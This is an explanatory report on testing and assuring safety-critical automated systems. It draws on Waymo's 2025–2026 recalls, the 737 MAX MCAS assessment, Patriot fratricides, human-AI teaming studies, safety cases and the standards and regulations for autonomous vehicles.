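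**School buses.** American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that some of its cars stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software then classed some cars as blocking the bus. The list of situations therefore included stopped buses, but it omitted the conflict between stopping for a bus and keeping out of its way, or at least no test caught it. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated the cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 of them in December.

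Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were travelling, according to an email from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office. That limit would have prevented the incidents whatever their cause. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reported that the district recorded another violation on 1 December, after the update. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents from January 2026.

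In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet decided. The fix was inadequate if the later violations had the same cause as the earlier ones, but if they had other causes, the list was missing further variants.

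On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The list of possible situations therefore included flooding, but the cars' response did not suit faster roads. That same day Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from places where this might happen again, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. In the filing, Waymo described the restrictions as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. The restrictions were not enough. In May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

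On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too high a priority to avoiding other hazards. The recognition software did not cover some types of roadworks, and the measures Waymo took after the April incidents did not cover the types that appeared in May.

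Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in roadworks. According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 entries into closed freeway lanes from 1 October. Three cars drove into roadworks on US Route 101 on 5 November. Three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its operating limits to reduce exposure to closures. The problem had been known for seven months by then, so the fix was clearly inadequate.

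On 6 November a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). This is the situation most likely to have been missing from the list. But the June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in roadworks, so Waymo had considered something similar.

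One of two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned police who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a collision on 8 May in which a car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The list of possible situations included hand signals but apparently not an officer who disappears from view after giving one. Waymo completed the software fix on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other recall covered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on that remedy.

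| Event | Most likely gap |
|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Listed without the relevant variant |
| School buses after the update | Inadequate fix or another missing variant; NHTSA is investigating |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Listed without the relevant variant |
| Flooded streets, May 2026 | Known but inadequately fixed |
| Freeway roadworks, April 2026 | Listed without the relevant variant |
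| Freeway roadworks, May 2026 | Missing variant, after an inadequate fix |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Known but inadequately fixed |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Possibly never listed |
| Hidden police officer, May 2026 | Listed without the relevant variant |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from driving on freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman told the Associated Press (2026) that the reason was "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. The DMV also noted that the November events followed corrective action for those in May. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In Engadget's *Waymo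 recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson described the recalls as "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety.

Both accounts may be accurate. The entries may be rare per freeway trip, even though they recurred after each fix. Waymo has not given the rate per trip. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. If each entry had carried a 24 per cent chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of no collisions in 11 independent entries.

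Only one of these events looks like something nobody had thought of. The public record may undercount such events, because a type of danger that nobody has recognised would not be reported or lead to a recall. Still, on this evidence, Waymo would have gained more from exploring variants of the situations already on its list, and testing its fixes against them, than from adding new types of situation.

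### Proof or argument

Engineers can prove that a list of situations is complete within a model. For example, a HAZOP team with 40 intended actions and seven guide words can show that it discussed all 280 combinations. Adding "everything else" also makes any list complete on paper, but it doesn't give testers a specific situation to test. Neither method shows that the model includes every action, person or object that matters in the real world. No amount of observation can show this either, because something that matters may be too rare to have been observed.

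A manufacturer can therefore only argue that its list is complete, not prove it, and some arguments are much better than others. It can show that separate teams using different methods found largely the same hazards, and that new types now rarely appear under definitions fixed in advance. It can also test how the car copes with a situation missing from the list. For example, engineers could withhold a known situation, such as a traffic break, from everyone who develops the software, then see whether the car slows down and keeps clear. Good results in several such trials would be evidence that the car can handle unlisted situations, which no catalogue can provide, although engineers can only withhold situations they have thought of.

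The DMV's conditions for lifting the ban raise the same difficulty. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo can draw up tests for construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV can check the results. But the two will have to agree on how much evidence is enough for the "other" situations.

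## Testing people and machines as one decision process

Many safety-critical systems rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, or on a machine to catch the person's. Their makers often test the machine in one programme and examine the people in another, but the two results do not give a failure rate for the person and machine working together.

Suppose a machine that screens X-ray images of luggage misses 1 weapon in 1,000, and a person who looks at the same images misses 1 in 100. If their errors were independent, together they would miss 1 in 100,000. But if the person misses 30 per cent of the weapons the machine misses, together they miss 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times as many.

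| Per million weapons | Independent errors | Person misses 30% of the machine's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Person misses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both miss | 10 | 300 |

Separate tests measure only the first two rows, which are the same in both columns. With those rates, the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000.

The result also depends on who makes the final decision. The table assumes that an alarm from either the person or the machine stops the bag. If the person can overrule the machine and wrongly dismisses 1 in 500 of its correct alarms, about 2,000 more weapons per million get through. The pair then misses about 2,300 per million, more than twice as many as the machine would miss alone.

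### Why their errors coincide

People and machines often work from the same information. A blurred image is hard for both to interpret, and an operator who sees only through the car's cameras cannot see what dirt on the lens hides.

People also rely on the machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Testing these radiologists with a reliable system would have revealed little of this drop in accuracy.

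People become less vigilant when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Making a machine more reliable can therefore cause its supervisor to miss a larger share of its errors, because there are fewer to find.

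Time pressure and unclear authority add to the problem. A person with ten seconds to decide may have no realistic choice but to accept the machine's answer. If two people can both stop a process, each may expect the other to do it.

### How nuclear regulators test a control room

The nuclear industry tests people and equipment together through integrated system validation. John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory defined this at a conference (proceedings in OECD NEA, 2021) as performance-based testing of whether hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support safe operation. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) developed the method in *Integrated System Validation* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose reviewers now use the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711).

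The team first chooses the operating conditions, which include normal work, instrument failures, accidents and the human actions that matter most in the plant's risk analysis. The team also has to cover conditions that make mistakes likely, such as misleading readings, a sudden rise in workload and the end of a night shift.

The participants should be real operators in complete crews, with a shift supervisor, and they should vary in experience as the plant's staff do. People who helped design the control room should not take part, because they know too much about it. The test team tries out the scenarios on a separate crew beforehand, because a crew that has seen an accident in rehearsal can no longer be tested fairly on it.

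The simulator needs the same displays, alarms and procedures as the real control room, and its plant model has to respond at the right speed. An alarm that would set off 40 others in the plant should set off the same 40 in the test. Crews also have to deal with calls from outside the control room.

Before the test, the team decides which measurements determine whether a crew passes. If it set a limit after seeing the results, it could choose one that every crew had met. If the safety analysis allows a crew 20 minutes to isolate a steam generator with a leaking tube, the team can make that limit a pass criterion. It may also record workload and how well the operators understood the situation, to help explain the result.

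A crew that takes 23 minutes has failed, even if the average is 12. The team records a human engineering discrepancy and looks for the cause, such as a confusing display, a poor procedure, inadequate training or a fault in the simulator. It then corrects the problem and repeats the relevant tests, since a new display can cause new mistakes. A late correction may mean rebuilding part of the control room, and Idaho National Laboratory recommends verification and validation throughout the design process.

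For newer reactor types, staff guidance in NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* directs reviewers towards the features and human actions that matter most for safety. This saves effort but makes the review more dependent on the risk analysis that identifies them.

### What six successful crews can show

Suppose six crews all isolate the leak in time. If the true failure rate were 39 per cent, all six would still succeed about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.61^6 is about 0.05. At 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only failure rates above 39 per cent. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would require 29 crews to succeed without a failure, and lowering it to 1 per cent would require 299, but a plant that works in shifts may have only five or six crews in all.

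Giving each crew ten scenarios produces 60 successful runs, which would support a limit of about 5 per cent if the runs were independent. They are not independent, because a crew with a poor supervisor may do badly in several scenarios, and a misleading display may cause every crew to fail in the same one.

Measuring how much time the crews had to spare gives more information than counting passes. Suppose the six crews took 11 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If times follow a normal distribution, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of crews would finish within about 18.4 minutes (11 plus 3.71 times 2). That is a much stronger claim from the same six crews, but the normal distribution may not hold, because a crew that mistakes the leak for a different fault may never isolate the leak.

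Control-room validation is good at exposing serious design problems, but it provides only weak evidence that the failure rate is low. The NRC combines it with design reviews, task analysis and operator training.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS worked in manual flight with the flaps retracted. It acted when either of two sensors measured too high an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the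 nose down again five seconds later.

When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the controls without exceptional skill or strength, re-trim at once to relieve the forces on the control column, and follow their memorised procedures. It also expected that if the stabiliser kept moving, pilots would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

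On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The classification determined how much protection the rest of the design needed. Boeing was in effect treating the pilots as one of the safeguards, and its safety assessment was largely based on the assumption that they would perform as needed.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt heavier forces on the column. In March 2016, after Boeing decided to change how MCAS worked at low speed, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and its classification stayed the same.

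The tests did not simulate the causes of the activation. A false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off alerts that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The simulator pilots experienced none of these warnings, so they faced one problem with clear symptoms. A crew in service would have to identify that problem among several warnings, some of them false.

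| | Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Crew's response to MCAS | Used the cutout switches, restored power, then cut it again | Countered more than 20 inputs, but not all of the last few | Used the cutout switches after the second input; electric trim later came back on |
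| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 people died | 157 people died |

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It stressed that it was not analysing the accident pilots' actions, which was for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators to do.

The sensor's false reading both activated MCAS and set off the distracting alerts, so the machine's failure made the human failure more likely. Testing the machine and the pilots separately misses this kind of dependence. Tests that only moved the stabiliser showed how pilots respond to that movement, but not how they respond when a failed sensor also sets off alerts.

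Three of the NTSB's seven recommendations concerned existing aircraft. The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure, other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators. Two more recommendations were for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for rules requiring their use. The FAA and industry had already reported in a 2002 joint study that methods of predicting human responses to failures needed improvement. The last two recommendations were for standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then for a requirement to install such systems.

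Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and to leave the pilots able to overcome it with the column. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union also had airline pilots of varying experience try the new procedures and training in a simulator.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can manoeuvre an airliner without a command from the pilots. It also required newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help crews to prioritise. Congress exempted the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the alerting requirement in 2022, on condition that Boeing add another angle-of-attack check and a way to silence a false stick shaker. These measures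 reduce the number of decisions that depend on a quick diagnosis, but they don't replace tests of how pilots respond to the failures that remain.

### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot missile

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 report, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules covered such missiles from all over the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment probably was not working, and the battery had poor communications with other units.

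The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed that a missile was coming towards them. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats, not on false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. The aircraft's track met the criteria for a missile, and the crew fired in self-defence without having to break a rule.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, this time after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust its software. It also noted that the campaign involved 41,000 sorties and 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million opportunities, an error rate of one in a million would produce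 two losses on average. An exercise with a few crews would be unlikely to reveal such a rare problem, but one that included deliberate false tracks could have shown whether operators questioned them.

### What the US rules on autonomous weapons require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, governs testing of such weapons today. It requires tests in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, and analysis of unexpected behaviour. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. They must also test each new operating state. The responsible service must monitor whether changes to the system or its surroundings require more testing.

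Under the directive, trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, know what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before they enter service. These officials must verify that the system, interface, doctrine and training together "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. That comes close to requiring a joint test, but the directive does not specify how many crews to test, their workload or an acceptable failure rate. It leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

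One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. A system like Patriot would therefore probably not need the review, although the testing rules would still apply. The directive defines a weapon as operator-supervised if its design lets a person stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Testers need experiments, not just the design, to determine whether a crew with one minute and a convincing false alarm can do so. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse such categories. Such confusion could also place a weapon under the wrong review.

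The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when military need is urgent. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still applies. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April under which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If operators move from starting actions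 to monitoring them, test results from the earlier arrangement will be a poor guide to the new one, because monitoring depends much more on vigilance.

Project teams may not follow a requirement. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey does not measure compliance with the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

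### When people and AI work together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, so adding a person to a very accurate machine does not necessarily make it safer. These experiments mostly predate current AI models, and many used volunteers on short tasks, so the averages should not be used to predict how a particular hospital or control room would perform.

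A later experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found a larger gap. It gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. When language models received the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Some participants left out important details, and some overlooked correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict how real users would fare. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only another test with people could establish that.

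The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a whole medical workflow. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's breast X-rays. In the new workflow, an AI system scored the images from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. If a tenth of women score 10, this takes 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a saving of 45 per cent. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* gives the actual saving as 44 per cent. The new workflow also found 29 per cent more cancers without more false positives.

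A higher detection rate could include cancers that would never have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. The trial had randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two workflows, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

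Those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. The difference is 12 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of about 35 per cent to an increase of about 19 per cent. The trial therefore supports the researchers' claim that the new workflow is not substantially worse, but it does not establish the claim in some headlines that AI "cuts" interval cancers.

MASAI is nevertheless much stronger evidence than separate tests of the software and the radiologists would have been. It measured outcomes for women under each arrangement, so the result already includes the effect of any tendency of the radiologists to trust a low score. But that result applies to a particular combination of software, readers and procedure. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. A clinic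 with a newer version, less experienced readers or a different rule for second readings would be using a combination that the trial did not test.

### Taking over a car, on board and from a distance

Some automated cars ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average response took 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and 600 metres in 20. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins an automatic stop.

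People took longer to respond when they were holding a phone or tablet, and responded faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. A study that gives each driver ten takeovers in an hour therefore produces more data but probably overstates how well drivers would respond on the road, where the first request might come after months of uneventful trips.

Response time is also an incomplete measure. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing that a van is passing on the left. The test has to continue until the driver has dealt with the situation, and testers have to record whether the steering and braking were safe. Drivers who never respond must stay in the results, since leaving them out makes the average response time look better than it is.

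A driverless car may instead send a question to a remote assistant, who advises it without steering. The assistant sees the scene through the car's cameras, after a delay, and often has to judge it within seconds. If the software draws a proposed path on the screen, the assistant may check that path and overlook a better one. A fair test would include wrong proposals and poor images, and count both dangerous approvals and needless refusals.

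One assistant also serves many cars, so a test with one car and one attentive person doesn't show the effect of workload. Suppose 50 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 100 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one question an hour, the assistants are busy half the time. If a power cut then makes 1,000 cars send a question at once, the last car waits 10 minutes for its answer.

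A similar failure occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat unlit signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation, and that a spike in these requests caused delays. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, so most handled the situation. The failure came from many cars requesting confirmation at once, which tests of individual cars or assistants would not have shown.

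### What a joint test has to vary

The test users have to include slow, inexperienced and overconfident people as well as the developers' best operators. Selecting them at random from the people who will do the job is better than asking for volunteers. If the service will hire hundreds of new assistants, a test with its first 20 is weak evidence of how later hires will perform.

The workload should range from hours in which nothing happens to several problems at once. People can fail through inattention when the workload is low and through overload when it is high, so a test at a moderate workload may miss both kinds of failure. The team also needs to include the alarms, phone calls and interruptions that accompany a real failure, which Boeing's tests left out.

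It is difficult to test how people respond to machine errors when the errors are as rare as in real use. In the luggage example, testers would have to show about 100,000 weapons to see 100 that the machine missed. They could plant errors instead, but if one suggestion in ten is wrong, people soon learn to check. Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into ordinary X-ray images during a shift, then notifies the screener that they were false. An equivalent for decision support would mix occasional wrong suggestions into routine work over many weeks, with a safeguard that stops anyone from acting on them. The errors should resemble the machine's real ones, because people catch absurd mistakes much more easily than plausible ones.

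Testers should also compare interfaces. They might have people record their own judgement before seeing the machine's output, or have the machine show its confidence, and then measure the errors that remain. They should test again whenever the display, the wording of an alert or the person with final authority changes, even if the software stays the same.

Five factors (users, workload, machine errors, interface and length of use) with three levels each give 243 combinations. Eleven well-chosen tests can cover every pair of levels from different factors, but each test needs enough people to show how much performance varies from person to person.

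The effects of long use are the hardest to test before release. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the study does not prove that the doctors lost skill. But if they did, a hospital that tested them only in the first week would overestimate how well they could later work when the AI failed. Repeating the test after six months, with the AI switched off for some cases, would give a better estimate.

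## Combining the evidence into a decision to release

When a driverless car is nearly ready for release, its makers may have a proof about its braking monitor, a coverage figure, simulation results, a driving record, lists of hazards and results from tests with remote assistants. No formula combines these into a decision, because they support different claims and depend on different assumptions. In a safety case, the makers explain how each piece of evidence bears on a single conclusion, so that others can check the reasoning.

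### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems. In their scheme, a claim is a statement about the system, evidence consists of facts, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence justifies the claim. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to confirm or refute, so the people writing the safety case break it down into sub-claims until evidence can settle each one directly. A claim they assert without justification is an assumption.

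Each step also needs a side claim that justifies it. If the writers split "the car is safe on freeways" into "safe by day" and "safe at night", the side claim is that day and night together cover all hours of operation. A reviewer might question that claim by asking which of the two includes dusk.

A defeater is a recorded reason for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recording of the car driving into a closed lane. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the discovery that every lane-closure test used the same cone spacing. Engineers could respond to that discovery by running more tests or narrowing the claim. If they do neither, they must explicitly accept the doubt as residual risk, according to Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance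 of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

### A safety case for freeway driving

Suppose the top claim is that one version of a car's software is acceptably safe without a human driver on a region's freeways in dry weather or light rain. Human drivers there have one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles, and the makers define "acceptably safe" as at most half that rate. The figures here are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
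|---|---|---|
| The car always keeps enough distance to stop | Proof about a monitor that can brake | Spray may mislead the sensors, and a wet road may weaken the brakes |
| The tests reached every part of the domain | Coverage of every pair of values in the scenario catalogue | A crash may need three conditions at once |
| Serious crashes are rare in the listed scenarios | Importance sampling in a simulator, which gives one per 40 million miles | The search may have missed a kind of failure |
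| Real driving agrees with the simulation | 5 million miles with a safety driver and no serious-injury crash | The distance is short, and the driver may have prevented crashes |
| The list omits no important situation | Hazard analyses by two teams, and few new types in recent driving | Both teams may have missed a type of lane closure |
| Remote assistants handle stopped cars safely | Tests with whole shifts, including a mass stop | Later recruits may perform worse |

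The driving record seems to be the weakest evidence, but its shortfall is easy to see, and the makers can reduce it by driving further. By the rule of three (3/p), they would need 60 million miles without a serious-injury crash to support the target. Driving 5 million miles supports only a limit 12 times higher.

The claim about the list of scenarios is weaker because nobody can see what is missing. If the list omits a type of lane closure, the coverage figure and the simulated crash rate stay the same, but both are inaccurate for real roads. Waymo suspended freeway driving in 2026 after its cars drove through roadworks at speed.

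Doubts about the individual sub-claims also add up. If the makers are 95 per cent confident in each of the six, the probability that all six are true could be as low as 70 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent overall, they would need more than 99 per cent confidence in each. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence in a whole case as "very much a research topic". Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results.

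### What three standards require

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many things that writers of the safety case must consider, but sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case and its claims still hold in service.

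ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires manufacturers to set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. They then derive a validation target from this criterion, such as driving a certain number of hours without a dangerous event.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. According to Chen and colleagues, its main subjects are hazards specific to AI, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring of the AI's behaviour in use.

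Suppose the car fails to detect a traffic cone at night. Under ISO 21448, engineers would examine how often this happens when every part is working, and whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they would check whether the training data included enough cones in the dark. Under UL 4600, they would have to include both findings in the argument that the whole car is safe, and measure how often it misses cones after release. None of the three standards sets an acceptable crash rate.

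### How safe is safe enough

The most common acceptance criterion compares the car with a human driver, but people disagree about which driver. In Britain, the Law Commissions consulted on three standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Respondents agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The department proposes the careful and competent driver, which it considers a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired.

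This standard is hard to express as a number. Crash statistics cover all drivers, and nobody keeps separate records for the careful ones. In workshops the department commissioned, people described careful and competent driving by how someone behaves, not how often they crash.

An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30 per cent, but pedestrian deaths would double. The Law Commissions' report covers equity in the distribution of risk as a separate topic.

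Another approach is to set a fixed target, as aviation does, rather than compare the car with human drivers. If each car drives 10,000 miles a year and the target is one death a year per million cars, the target allows one death per 10 billion miles. That rate is about 109 times lower than the rate for American drivers in 2013. A fixed target is clear, but road testing cannot show that a car meets one this strict.

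British safety law often requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Makers must then adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a second radar costs £400 per car and would prevent four deaths over the life of 100,000 cars. That is £10 million per death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the cost is five times the benefit, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate. This criterion can require improvements even when a car is already safer than human drivers. But meeting it does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable, so regulators often combine it with an upper limit on risk.

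The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wants regulators to set the acceptable level of safety, leaving manufacturers only to show that they meet it. This seems right, because a company that sets its own level has a financial interest in a low one.

### The United Nations regulation

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that they have nearly the same content but different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, including Japan and EU members, where an authority approves vehicles before sale. It binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which decide whether to write it into national law.

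Both require the driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The performance rules are qualitative. Sidley quotes one from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, the organisation and procedures they use to control risk from design to retirement, including among their suppliers. The requirement exists because a company's habits can make a car dangerous. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone, and federal investigators criticised the company's risk assessment and its oversight of drivers. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the Gaps* argues that technical measures alone cannot reduce the residual risk of such systems to a tolerable level.

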